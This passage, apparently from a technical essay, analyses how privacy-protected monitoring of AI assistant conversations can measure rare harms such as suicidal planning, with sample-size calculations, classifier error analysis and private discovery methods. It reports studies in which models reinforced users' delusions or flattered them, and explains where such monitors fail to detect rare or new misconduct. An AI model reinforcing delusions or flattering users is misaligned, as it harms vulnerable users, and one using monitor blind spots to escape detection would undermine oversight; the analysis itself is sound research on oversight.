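ln(1 + 0.001 × (e^3.7 − 1)) = 0.04

for any conversation that might have been sampled. That lower figure applies only if nobody knows which conversations the sample contains. It also covers one conversation and not one user. Someone with 100 eligible conversations would have a user-level ε of up to 4.

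The clusters support the argument for open-ended analysis better than *Urania*'s original tests did. One was titled "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores", a topic nobody would have listed in advance. Evidently, a system with a strong formal privacy guarantee can still find an unusually specific topic if it has enough traffic. But this topic was a popular trend, and the researchers dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. They were also not looking for misconduct, which may be far less common and which people may try to hide.

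Private discovery is particularly difficult for small categories. *SHIP*, the Google system that releases a synthetic table, has a model suggest categories that the noise may have hidden, based on a description of the dataset, the categories already found and the model's general knowledge. In tests on WildChat, *SHIP*'s accuracy on factual questions about the data was on average 12.7 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. For the rarest behaviours, though, this approach means relying again on a list of what a person or model expected to find.

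### What the guarantee leaves untouched

*Urania*'s guarantee covers only the summaries and statistics that it publishes. As with any central guarantee, a thief or a court could still obtain the stored transcripts, the summaries of individual conversations and the record of which conversation went into which cluster.

Removing names from the stored text would not make it harmless either. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examines ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages in which users described their own demographics, then used a language model to infer those demographics from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, and most of that information was already present in the first 5% of a person's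 history. The model also misclassified half of the women as men, and such errors could do harm too.

Supporters can answer that providers would keep transcripts anyway, to investigate abuse, so analysing them adds little risk. This is reasonable where providers do keep them, but that is becoming less common for business customers. Anthropic's pilot excluded its business plans, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes an arrangement similar to OpenAI's, in which data used to detect misuse can stay in the customer's own cloud storage. If a provider keeps transcripts only for monitoring, the added risk is no longer small.

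Anthropic could act on what Clio found because it could link the findings to accounts, and a formal guarantee would also remove that link. A provider could use private summaries to notice a suspicious pattern and then search the transcripts for those responsible, but the guarantee would not cover that search.

The provider also controls what an outside monitor learns from the analysis. Anthropic let its research partners publish findings it might not like, but its staff ran every analysis, reviewed every open-ended cluster and made the final decision on what to share. They altered or removed fewer than 5% of the clusters in each study and gave reasons. A regulator investigating the provider would have to trust such reasons or ask for the transcripts.

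## Can rare behaviours be measured?

Local noise obscures rare behaviours most, and many of the behaviours a regulator would most want to track are rare. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that in a given week 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

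### Where the figures come from

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and used a system that flags conversations in live traffic. It did not report a sample size, a margin of error, or the flagging system's error rate. It called the figures an initial analysis that could change materially as its definitions and methods improved.

OpenAI also acknowledges that rare events are hard to count, because its system can't catch a useful share of the real cases without raising some false alarms. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

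Newer rates are hard to find. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported improved test results but no new prevalence figures. It noted that some warning signs, like some of the abuse that Clio found, become clear only when separate conversations are considered together. By September, more than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 2025 rates still held, 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning, but outsiders cannot check whether the rates have changed.

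One reason to want an independent check is a warning from Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them (quoted in Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*).

### How many users one estimate takes

Suppose a monitor wants to estimate the 0.15% rate with a standard error of a tenth of that, or 0.015 percentage points. A 95% interval would then run from about 0.12% to 0.18%. With true answers, the calculation is

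n = 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.00015² ≈ 67,000 users

About 100 of these users would have the behaviour. A count of 100 typically varies by about 10 from sample to sample, which meets the required precision of one tenth.

With randomised response at ε = 1, the standard error for a rare behaviour is 0.96/√n, as calculated earlier. Setting this equal to 0.00015 gives

n = (0.96 / 0.00015)² ≈ 41 million users

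That is about 600 times as many. The monitor would receive about 11 million yes reports, only about 45,000 of them from users who really had the behaviour. If everyone takes part and each user answers one question, 800 million users are enough to measure 19 features of this kind, and a billion are enough for 24. If only a tenth of the 800 million took part, there would be enough users for one.

The 0.07% rate for psychosis or mania is about half as common, but it requires 188 million users for the same relative precision, more than four times as many. For a rare behaviour with rate p, the number of users needed for a standard error of p/10 is roughly

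- 100/p with true answers
- 92/p² with local noise at ε = 1

Halving the rate therefore doubles the first number and quadruples the second. For a behaviour that affects one user in 10,000, the second formula gives 9.2 billion users, more than the world's population.

Central noise avoids this almost entirely. At ε = 1 it adds an error of about 1.4 people to a count that already varies by about 10, so roughly 68,000 users would be enough. For rare behaviours, the choice between local and central noise often determines whether a usable estimate is possible.

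### What a larger ε costs

The number of users needed falls quickly as ε rises. The next table repeats the calculation for the 0.15% behaviour. Its last two columns show how likely an observer should think it is that a named user's yes report is true. One observer knows only the general rate. The other already thought there was a 10% chance that this user's true answer was yes, perhaps because the user had recently been in hospital.

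| ε | Users per feature | Features that 800 million users support | Belief after a yes, starting from 0.15% | Belief after a yes, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 million | 19 | 0.4% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.1 million | 98 | 1.1% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.91 million | about 880 | 7.6% | 86% |

Setting ε = 4 is less safe than the fourth column suggests. Although more than nine in ten of the people who send a yes don't have the behaviour, people who send one are about 50 times as likely to have it as the average user. An insurer or employer that obtained the reports might find a list of these people useful and would not care much that most of the names were wrong. For the user who had been in hospital, sending a yes at ε = 4 comes close to a disclosure.

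Shuffling would hide the users' names and make ε = 4 much easier to defend, if the shuffler is honest. Without shuffling, deniability is weakest for the users with the most to lose, because other people are likely to suspect them already.

### Comparing model versions

Comparing two versions of a model takes more users still. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the change has to be 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. Suppose a rate falls by half, from 0.15% to 0.075%, and different people use each version. At ε = 1, each report contributes a variance of about 0.92, so each version needs

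2.8² × (0.92 + 0.92) / 0.00075² ≈ 26 million users

With true answers, it would need about 31,000 users per version. Detecting a fall of a fifth, from 0.15% to 0.12%, would take 161 million users per version at ε = 1.

Even these numbers are too favourable for monitoring an assistant's behaviour. The 0.15% describes what users write, and only some of those users receive a bad response. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the rate before or after. If one in ten of the users in the 0.15% had received a bad response under the old version, the rate among all users would have been 0.015%. Detecting a 65% fall in that rate would take 1.5 billion users per version at ε = 1, or 32 million at ε = 4. With true answers, about 167,000 users per version would be enough.

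A monitor also cannot restrict the question to users who mention suicide, because asking a user would reveal that they had mentioned it. A simulation can include only users in crisis. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI models, simulated over 50,000 conversations between such users and 77 model variants, and published the results in August 2026. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Because every simulated user is in crisis, telling 36% from 69% takes only about 30 independent conversations per model.

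Testing with simulated users is better than noised reports for comparing versions on a known danger. It can also repeat the same situation with each model, which is impossible with real users. But it cannot estimate how many real users encounter the behaviour, and the results depend on how realistic the simulated users are. Transluce used anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic to check how realistic they are.

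### Countries, age groups and small developers

An estimate for one country or age group can draw only on reports from that group. If all 8 million users in a country with 1% of ChatGPT's users answered a single question about the 0.15% behaviour at ε = 1, the standard error would be 0.034 percentage points, nearly a quarter of the rate. If each person instead answered one of the 19 questions that the worldwide population can support, the standard error would be 0.15 points, as large as the rate. A monitor could therefore have good worldwide estimates for all 19 behaviours but know almost nothing about how their rates differ between countries.

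More common behaviours are much easier to measure. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers chat with ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. Measuring a rate of 2% to within a tenth of its value at ε = 1 would take reports from about 235,000 teenagers. OpenAI already has exact usage times, but it would need the same number of reports to measure a similarly common behaviour that it could not observe.

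A developer with 1 million users would get a standard error of 0.096 percentage points at ε = 1. For the 0.15% behaviour, the 95% interval would run from −0.04% to 0.34%, so the developer could not tell whether the behaviour occurred. For behaviours that affect about 1% of users or more, the standard error would be no more than about a tenth of the rate.

The next table collects these calculations. "Measure" means a standard error of a tenth of the rate, and "detect" means an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the users of both versions counted together. The last three columns give the smaller of the two values of ε that would be enough if every user answered the same single question.

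| Task | Users needed at ε = 1 | Users needed at ε = 4 | 800 million users | 8 million users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a 2% rate | 0.24 million | 0.01 million | ε = 1 | ε = 1 | ε = 1 |
| Measure a 0.15% rate | 41 million | 0.91 million | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 4 |
| Measure a 0.07% rate | 188 million | 4.0 million | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | Neither |
| Detect a fall of half from 0.15% | 51 million | 1.1 million | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | Neither |
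| Detect a fall of a fifth from 0.15% | 322 million | 7.1 million | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | Neither |
| Detect a 65% fall from 0.015% | 3 billion | 63 million | ε = 4 | Neither | Neither |

If answers were collected without local noise, none of these tasks would need more than about 470,000 users, so even the small developer could do them all. Adding noise centrally at ε = 1 would raise that number only slightly.

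### The error that more users cannot remove

All of these calculations assume that the classifier on the user's device is always right. Suppose instead that it catches every real case of the 0.15% behaviour but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the users who don't have it. The share of users flagged is then

0.0015 + 0.001 × 0.9985 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

The estimate is two-thirds too high, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of users correctly. If all 800 million users answered this question at ε = 1, the standard error from the noise would be 0.0034 percentage points. The classifier's error would be about 30 times as large, and adding users would not reduce it.

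When a behaviour is rare, missed cases distort the estimate less than false alarms do, because nearly every user is someone the classifier could wrongly flag. Missing a fifth of real cases would lower an estimate of 0.15% to 0.12%, whereas falsely flagging one user in a thousand would raise it by 0.1 percentage points.

Randomised response produces false alarms too, and far more of them, but its designers set the rate, so the collector can subtract them exactly. The same correction works for a classifier if the monitor knows how often it is wrong:

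true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

If the monitor assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.1% when the true rate is 0.05%, the corrected figure will be about 0.1% instead of 0.15%. The correction is useful here only if the false-alarm rate is known to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

Existing classifiers can overcount rare behaviours even when they make few errors. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model built to detect signs of suicide risk or self-harm in conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. Clinicians who did not know the model's results read a random sample of 600 conversations and found such signs in six. The model flagged those six and five others, so its count was nearly double the true one, even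 though it was right about 99.2% of the conversations without such signs.

At a true rate of 0.15% among ChatGPT users, a classifier with the same accuracy would flag about 1% of users, and only about 15% of the flags would be correct. Subtracting the expected false alarms would not correct the estimate, because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 600 conversations and could be anywhere between 0.3% and 1.9%. This matters less for Ash, because Stamatis and colleagues deliberately made the model overcautious, knowing that clinicians review what it flags.

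Computing one feature per user makes false alarms even more common. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, and its errors are independent, someone with 20 conversations in a week has about a 2% chance of a false flag. Real errors probably cluster in certain users, which would lower that figure somewhat, but heavy users would still look worse than they are.

The choice of definition can matter more than the classifier's accuracy. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports published estimates that range from 3% to 70% of AI users, partly because the sources defined such use differently. The assistant's replies are also hard to judge. In OpenAI's own tests, clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so there may be no correct answer for the classifier to match.

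### Why test accuracy may not carry over to live traffic

A monitor could measure a classifier's accuracy on test data and use it to correct the live figures. This works only if the classifier makes errors at the same rate on live data as on test data. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, gives good reasons to doubt that it does.

Researchers built detectors for eight behaviours that could contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions, or asking a user to stay because the assistant would miss them. They trained the detectors on 47,062 AI responses, mostly to prompts designed to provoke these behaviours. The best detector was a cascade, in which a simple classifier screens each response and a language model then judges the suspicious ones. On test data with human labels, 86% of its flags were correct and it caught 76% of real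 cases, averaged over the eight behaviours.

The researchers then ran four detectors on 10,066 responses from the ordinary chatbot conversations in WildChat. The share of responses with at least one flag varied almost tenfold:

| Detector | Flags that were correct on the test data | WildChat responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 76% | 3.2% |
| Neural network | 80% | 3.8% |
| Language model alone | 80% | 0.4% |
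| Cascade | 86% | 1.5% |

The last two flag rates may have been swapped, because the cascade flags a response only if the language model agrees and so should not flag more than the language model alone. Either way, detectors with similar test scores would give a monitor very different flag rates for the same conversations. Akpinar and colleagues do not treat any of these figures as a prevalence estimate. On the outside datasets they checked only flagged responses, not a representative sample of the rest, so they could not tell how many cases the detectors had missed.

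Rare behaviours are hard to measure partly because the share of flags that are correct falls as the behaviour becomes rarer, even if the classifier doesn't change. epocrates, a medical information service, describes a classifier for mental-health conversations that caught 87% of real cases and correctly left 95% of the others unflagged. In its test sample, 67% of the flags were correct, which implies that about a tenth of the conversations were real cases. If only 0.15% of conversations were real cases, 2.5% of the flags would be correct.

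Calibrated scores have the same weakness. Calibration adjusts a classifier's scores so that about 70% of the responses scored at 70% show the behaviour. If the test data contain many more real cases than live traffic, a score of 70% will be far too high in live traffic. A monitor can correct for this if only the rate of the behaviour differs, but not if people also talk to the assistant differently.

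Role-play is one such difference. Akpinar and colleagues excluded it from their training data, then tested the detectors on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. The language model flagged 26.7% of the responses for claiming to have a body. Over three-quarters of the flagged responses contained stage directions between asterisks, compared with a quarter of the unflagged ones. The researchers could not tell whether the flags were right without more labelling. Only about 38% of the simple classifier's flags were correct, half the share on the test data. If an assistant's users began to role-play more, a monitor using these detectors might report that the assistant was getting worse.

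False alarms distort comparisons between versions less, because a constant false-alarm rate cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the other. But a new version may write differently, which could change that rate. If warmer language raised it from 0.10% to 0.13%, a behaviour with a steady rate of 0.15% would appear to have increased by a fifth.

### Checking flags that nobody may read

The usual way to find such errors is to read a sample of the flagged conversations. OpenAI, for instance, has a small team review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others. With local noise, the provider cannot reliably tell which users to ask for their conversations. In the example with 0.25% of users flagged, only 0.7% of the people who send a yes at ε = 1 would have a flagged conversation, rising to 12% at ε = 4.

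Akpinar and colleagues suggest testing classifiers on synthetic conversations and public datasets before deployment, so that nobody has to read live traffic routinely. This can expose faults such as the confusion over role-play, but they warn that calibration may not carry over to live traffic. If noise is added centrally in sealed hardware, a larger model could recheck the flagged conversations there and release only a noised count of disagreements. This would detect the smaller model's mistakes, except those the larger model also makes.

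The remaining option is to ask users for permission. Anthropic compared Claude's labels with those of human raters on conversations that users had opted in to share. A monitor could recruit a panel in the same way, and the panel's devices could upload only the conversations that the classifier flagged. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.015 points, it would need

0.001 × 0.999 / 0.00015² ≈ 44,000 volunteers

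Human reviewers would need to read the conversations of only about 110 flagged users, about 44 of whom would be false alarms. Estimating how many cases the classifier missed would take more reading, because those cases would be scattered among the unflagged conversations.

But the other 66 flagged volunteers would be real cases, enough to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of about 12%. The panel needed to correct the noised reports would therefore be nearly enough to measure the rate without them. The 41 million noised reports would still be useful if people who volunteer their conversations encounter the behaviour more or less often than everyone else. Even then, the correction would be valid only if the classifier had the same false alarm rate for volunteers and everyone else.

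## Feature lists that are long, structured or changing

The error bounds for d features describe a worst case in which the features are unrelated and about half of users have each one. Real behaviours are easier to monitor in some ways, because most rates stay about the same from week to week, some behaviours occur together, and most users encounter few of them. A monitor can use some of this structure, but usually only if it is known in advance. The list of features also changes over time, which the bounds don't account for.

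### When only one behaviour has changed

Suppose a monitor knows the rates of 100 behaviours under an old model, and a new version changes only one of them. If each user's software subtracts the old rate from each feature, 99 of the features average zero. Statisticians call such a list of averages sparse. With d features, n users and no privacy protection, sparsity reduces the total squared error from order d/n to order log(d)/n, so the list can be far longer than the number of users.

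With local noise it helps much less. Duchi and colleagues prove that, if every user reports once and the questions do not depend on earlier answers, the minimax error for ε up to 1 is of order

d × log(d) / (nε²)

This error is lower than the usual d²/(nε²) because the collector can set every estimate below a cutoff to zero, which removes the errors on the unchanged features. The estimate for the feature that did change is still as noisy as before. The cutoff has to exceed the largest of d noise values, which adds the factor of log(d). Once there are as many features as users, the estimates are useless.

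### Finding the feature first, then measuring it

Duchi and colleagues suggested that a collector might do better by changing the method once it had identified the important features. Duchi and Rogers show how this works when exactly one average differs from zero:

1. The collector divides half of the users into d equal groups, and each group reports on one feature.
2. It picks the feature whose estimate is furthest from zero.
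3. The other half of the users all report on that feature.

Each user still sends only one report. With enough users, the collector almost always picks the right feature, and the error is then of order 1/(nε²), the same as if that feature were the only one on the list.

With a million users, ε = 1 and 100 behaviours with rates near 2%, each behaviour gets 5,000 reports in the first round, which gives a standard error of 0.97/√5,000, or 1.4 percentage points. In the second round, 500,000 reports on the chosen behaviour reduce the standard error to 0.14 points, a seventh of what a single round would give. But the largest first-round error among the 99 unchanged behaviours is typically nearly 4 points, so a behaviour has to change by about 6 points for the collector to pick it 95% of the time. If its rate rose from 2% to 3%, the collector would usually pick an unchanged behaviour and use the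 second round to measure that one instead.

The method therefore does not contradict the lower bounds. Duchi and Rogers keep d fixed while n grows without limit, so any given change eventually becomes detectable, but for any particular n some changes are too small to find. Duchi and Ruan (2018), in *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation*, prove that in the worst case the error stays at order d/(nε²), even if the collector adapts each question to all earlier reports and uses a weaker definition of privacy.

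A collector can also use more than two rounds. *Unified lower bounds for interactive high-dimensional estimation under information constraints* (2020) describes a protocol that, when s features have changed, drops the least promising features round by round until 3s remain, and then measures those. *The Role of Interactivity in Structured Estimation* (Acharya, Canonne and colleagues, 2022) shows that in the worst case this saves only a logarithmic factor. With 50 changed features out of 1,000, the factor is about six, ignoring constants.

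Extra rounds reduce the number of users needed far more if the changed features are next to each other in the list. For a given target error, Acharya and colleagues find that the number falls from order (sd + d log d)/ε² to order (s² + d)/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. With 1,000 features (d) and a block of 30 (s), that is about 21 times fewer users. The reason is clearest when the whole block changes by a similar amount. The collector can then start with every thirtieth feature, because one of them must lie in the block.

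A monitor could group its list the same way, with all the questions about flattery together, and start with one question from each group. This would work well if a new model became more flattering in general, but it would miss a change in a single behaviour that was not covered in the first round.

### Behaviours that occur together

Duchi and Rogers show that perfectly correlated features are no harder to estimate than one. In their example, every user who encounters one of 100 behaviours encounters all of them, so one bit determines the other 99. Each user's software applies randomised response to a single bit, which gives every feature a squared error of order 1/(nε²). With a million users and a 2% rate, the standard error is 0.10 percentage points instead of 0.97. This also works if some features are the exact reverse of others, as long as the collector knows which.

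Duchi and Rogers call the example stylised and consider the general case of correlated features a major open question. The collector has to know the pattern beforehand, and noised reports are a poor way to learn it. A list of 100 behaviours contains 4,950 pairs. If each of a million users reported whether they had encountered both behaviours in one random pair, each pair would get about 200 reports, and its estimate would have a standard error of 6.8 percentage points.

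A monitor could instead learn how features correlate from volunteers or public conversations, but it would then have to assume that those correlations still hold after the next model update. If a new version stopped flattering users but still encouraged their false beliefs, a monitor that asked only about flattery and relied on the old correlation would wrongly conclude that both had improved.

### Errors for the actual population

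A monitor measures one actual population, which may be much easier to estimate than the worst case. Duchi and Ruan therefore study a local version of the minimax error. They pair the actual population with the alternative that makes estimation hardest, and ask how small an error the best method for that pair can achieve.

Under local privacy, the smallest achievable error depends on how far the quantity being estimated can move when a share of about 1/√(nε²) of the population changes. With a million users and ε = 1, that share is 0.1%. Replacing that many users can move the rate of a yes/no behaviour by 0.1 percentage points, whether the rate starts near zero or at 50%. The squared error is therefore at least of order 1/(nε²), however rare the behaviour is.

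Without privacy, estimates for rare behaviours have smaller errors, because the squared error is p(1 − p)/n for a rate p. Once noise is added, a single yes no longer proves that the rate is above zero. For moderate ε, no locally private method could improve on randomised response's poor results for rare behaviours by more than a constant factor, even if it were designed for a population in which the behaviour is rare. Duchi and Ruan also prove that a method that beats their bound for one population must do worse for another.

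For more complicated quantities, tailoring the method to the actual population can help. One estimator takes rough measurements from n^(2/3) of the n users, or 10,000 out of a million, and uses them to design a better question for the rest. In tests that repeatedly sampled protein measurements from 7,466 cells, it was more accurate than a minimax method in 66% of comparisons at ε = 1 with about 75,000 samples. With about 15,000 samples, that fell to 32%, probably because the rough measurements were too inaccurate to design a good question.

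### When each user encounters only a few behaviours

The most useful structure may be sparsity, where most rows are nearly all zeros. The bound for vectors is r²d/(nε²), where r is the greatest Euclidean length a row can have. A row with at most k yeses has length at most √k. If no user reports more than k yeses, the squared error per feature is therefore of order k/(nε²), regardless of how many features are on the list.

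*Collect at Once, Use Effectively* (2017) reaches a related conclusion for single-round methods. If every record has length at most 1 and the absolute values of the averages have a bounded sum, the error grows only with the logarithm of d. This is compatible with the negative result for sparse averages, where only one average differed from zero but any user's row could be full of non-zero entries, and the noise had to hide them all.

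With PrivUnit at ε = 1, the squared error per feature is about 6.3k/n. For a million users and a cap of three yeses, the standard error is

√(6.3 × 3 / 1,000,000) = 0.0043, or about 0.4 percentage points

whether the list has 100 features or 1,000. Asking each user about one random feature gives 0.97 points for 100 features and 3.1 for 1,000. The cap is worthwhile once the list is about seven times as long as the cap.

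The disadvantage is that each device has to compute every feature, and the software has to discard any yeses above the cap. Discarding them lowers the estimates, particularly for behaviours concentrated among heavy users. In the OpenAI and MIT study, a small group of users set off classifiers far more often than everyone else, so a cap would remove some of the evidence about the people most affected. Raising the cap from three to twelve would double the standard error.

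### Averages and clusters of embeddings

An embedding describes a conversation with several hundred numbers, and can reflect behaviours that nobody has written a question about. Suppose each of a million users contributes one embedding with 768 coordinates and length 1. At ε = 1 the noise moves their average by about

√(6.3 × 768 / 1,000,000) = 0.07

Two embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so if the conversations of 2% of users changed completely, the average would move by at most 0.04. A monitor comparing averages would probably miss this shift. The standard error is only 0.0025 in any one direction chosen beforehand, but choosing a direction is much like writing a question.

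Reducing the number of dimensions does not necessarily reduce the error. In *Fast Optimal Locally Private Mean Estimation via Random Projections*, Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2023) project each user's vector onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions before adding noise. This greatly reduces the computation and the amount of data each device sends. But the method still estimates the average in all the original dimensions, and its error is almost exactly the lowest possible for that task, which grows with d.

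To reduce the error further, the monitor has to use the same projection for everyone and discard the information outside it. With a single random projection to 50 dimensions, rescaled to preserve typical distances, the noise falls from 0.07 to about 0.018. Distances between averages are usually right to within about 10%, so the monitor is more likely to notice a change. But the projection discards about 93% of the squared length of a typical change, which makes it hard to work out what changed. The monitor could instead keep the directions in which public conversations vary most, though a new kind of misconduct may lie in a direction where they hardly vary.

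Another option is to group public conversations into clusters beforehand and have each device report which cluster its conversation is closest to. Each device then answers one question with mutually exclusive answers instead of reporting hundreds of coordinates, so with a million users the standard error stays at about 0.19 percentage points per cluster. The report discards everything else about the conversation and, as with synthetic conversations, cannot show that a behaviour is new.

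*Locally Private k-Means in One Round* (2021) finds the clusters from noised reports instead. The error of its basic algorithm grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it first projects the vectors to a number of dimensions of order log K, where K is the number of clusters. This roughly preserves the k-means cost (the sum of squared distances between the points and their cluster centres) of every possible grouping. The algorithm then estimates the centres in the original space. But a group containing one in a thousand users contributes very little to the k-means cost, so a clustering with a low k-means cost can easily merge that group into a larger one.

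### When the questions change

After an incident, a monitor will want to add questions. If each user answers one question chosen at random, going from 20 questions to 25 raises the standard errors by only 12%. An urgent question needs more than an equal share of the reports. A monitor with a million users could assign half of them to the urgent question, which would give it a standard error of 0.14 points at a 2% rate. The standard error for each of the other 20 questions would rise from 0.43 to 0.61 points. The new question would still have no earlier figure for comparison.

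Updating a classifier is more troublesome because it changes what the question means under the same name. If the old classifier flagged 2.0% of users and the new one flags 2.3%, the published rate rises even though the assistant has not changed. The monitor can measure the difference by using both versions for a while. If five million users report on the behaviour at ε = 1, half of them with each classifier, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09 percentage points.

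Without privacy, running both classifiers on the same conversations would measure the difference far more precisely than using separate groups. If they disagreed about 0.2% of users, five million true answers would give a standard error of √(0.002/5,000,000), or 0.002 points. With local noise, the monitor can ask each user whether only the old classifier flagged them, only the new one did, or the two agreed. The standard error is then 0.08 points, hardly better than with separate groups. Duchi and Ruan describe this problem. The noise has to be large enough to hide any possible answer, so it helps little that the true answers hardly vary.

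Over ten updates, these errors would add up to about 0.25 points in a series linked in this way. That might be tolerable for a behaviour with a rate of 2%, but at a rate of 0.15%, the error from a single update is already half the rate. Comparing the classifiers on public conversations would avoid the noise, but the result may not hold for live traffic.

### Finding behaviours that are on no list

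Some methods of local differential privacy can find common items without a list of candidates. Researchers call these items heavy hitters. Bun, Nelson and Stemmer (2017), in *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy*, describe a method that resembles Apple's search for new words:

1. A public hash function gives every possible item one of a limited number of labels.
2. Each item is also a string of symbols, such as eight bytes for a 64-bit item. The collector assigns each user one position in the string, and the user's device sends a noised report of the label and the symbol at that position.
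3. For each label, the collector takes the most common symbol at each position and joins them into a candidate.
4. It estimates how many users have each candidate and keeps the common ones.

If two items share a label, the collector can mix up their symbols. Earlier researchers repeated the procedure to deal with this, which used more of the privacy budget. Bun and colleagues instead use a separate hash function for each position and encode the items with an error-correcting code, so the collector can recover an item even if some of its symbols are wrong. When the permitted chance of failure is one in 1,000, this lowers the error by a factor of about 2.6, ignoring constant factors. *Local Differential Privacy* (2019) summarises another method, TreeHist, which searches a tree of possible items and discards unpromising branches as it goes.

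All such methods miss items that too few people have. If only one person has an item, the reports look almost the same as if nobody had it. The smallest share of users that a method can reliably find is of order

√(log|X| / (nε²))

where |X| is the number of possible items. Bun and colleagues' method reaches this threshold, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. For 64-bit items, log|X| is 64 × 0.693, or 44.4. With 100 million users and ε = 1, the threshold is √(44.4/100,000,000), or about 0.07%. The next table gives it for other cases, still before constants:

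| Users | 20-bit items | 64-bit items | People who must share a 64-bit item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.37% | 0.67% | 6,700 |
| 100 million | 0.037% | 0.067% | 67,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.012% | 0.021% | 211,000 |

The detection threshold depends much less on the number of possible items than on the number of users. There are about 18 trillion times as many 64-bit items as 20-bit ones, but the threshold is less than twice as high. A monitor would need about 2 billion users to find a behaviour that affects 0.015% of them.

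The constants make this worse. *Practical Locally Private Heavy Hitters* (2017) gives a proven error bound for one counting method, with a leading constant of 400. For a single item, 100 million users, ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is nearly 20 million people. Real errors are much smaller than such proofs guarantee.

A simple version of the four steps gives a more realistic figure. With 100 million users and eight positions, each position gets 12.5 million reports. The best method for mutually exclusive answers has a standard error of √(3.68/12,500,000), or 0.054 percentage points, for each combination of label and symbol. For a 90% chance that the right symbol beats all 255 wrong ones at every position, the item's rate has to be about five standard errors, or nearly 0.3%, which is twice OpenAI's estimate for conversations with signs of suicidal planning.

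A behaviour must also be represented as an item before it can be counted. The protocols in *Locally Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Identification* (2017) require a fixed set of possible items, which the paper names as a limitation. They also count only exact matches, which works better for words and web addresses than for misconduct. For example, a device could convert a conversation's embedding into 64 bits, each recording which side of a random plane the embedding lies on. Two conversations whose embeddings are 20 degrees apart would agree on any one bit with probability 0.89, but on all 64 with probability 0.0005. Reports of the same new behaviour would be spread over thousands of codes, each with far fewer reports than the threshold. With 20 bits, the probability of a full match rises to 0.09, but more unrelated conversations then share a code.

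A model on the device could instead describe the assistant's conduct with three words from a fixed vocabulary of 2,000. This allows about 1.3 billion combinations, and the threshold for 100 million users is 0.046%, ignoring constant factors. This method works only if the model always picks the same three words for the same misconduct.

Central noise makes discovery much easier. *Distributed Private Heavy Hitters* (2012) proves that any method with local noise has an error of at least order √n people, even when counting one common item. This limit does not apply to central noise. *CALLIOPE* (2026) uses central noise to find topics in AI conversations without the embeddings and clusters that *Urania* relies on. A language model writes a short summary and some keywords for each conversation. The system counts the keywords and uses a private test to release only the common ones. A model then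 proposes topics based on the most common keywords and assigns each summary to one of them.

In a simple version of such a test, each conversation contributes one keyword, and the system adds Laplace noise to the counts. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the cutoff is

1 + ln(1/(2 × 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 19 conversations

A keyword that appeared in just 30 conversations would almost always pass, even in a pool of 100 million. With local noise, a monitor could expect to find an item only if about 67,000 people had it in common, or nearly 300,000 with the simple method.

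## Users who are not independent or alike

The error bounds and confidence intervals so far mostly treat users as independent draws from one population. Real users of AI assistants don't fit this assumption, because a few of them account for much of the use, only some agree to report, and a viral prompt can change what thousands of them do in the same week. Local noise still works under these conditions, but problems arise when a monitor generalises from the people who reported to everyone else, or from one week to the next.

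### What the noise still guarantees

Suppose n particular users report on one yes/no behaviour by randomised response at ε = 1. Take their true answers as fixed, whatever produced them. The collector's correction turns each report into a number that equals the user's true answer (0 or 1) on average over the device's random choices. The variance of that number is

0.731 × 0.269 / 0.462² = 0.92

whether the true answer is yes or no. The devices make their random choices separately, so the collector can average the corrected reports and estimate the true share among these n users with the usual standard error of 0.96/√n. No step assumes that the users resemble each other or act independently. With a million reporters, a monitor can safely state what share of those million people the classifier flagged that week, give or take 0.19 percentage points.

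The lower bounds also still hold. They apply to the worst case, and a method that allows for other populations must still handle independent, identical users, so its worst case is at least as hard.

The monitor cannot validly generalize from the reporters to all users. The usual confidence interval is also invalid if the monitor applies it to other people or other weeks, because it accounts only for error from the noise and random sampling.

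### Heavy users

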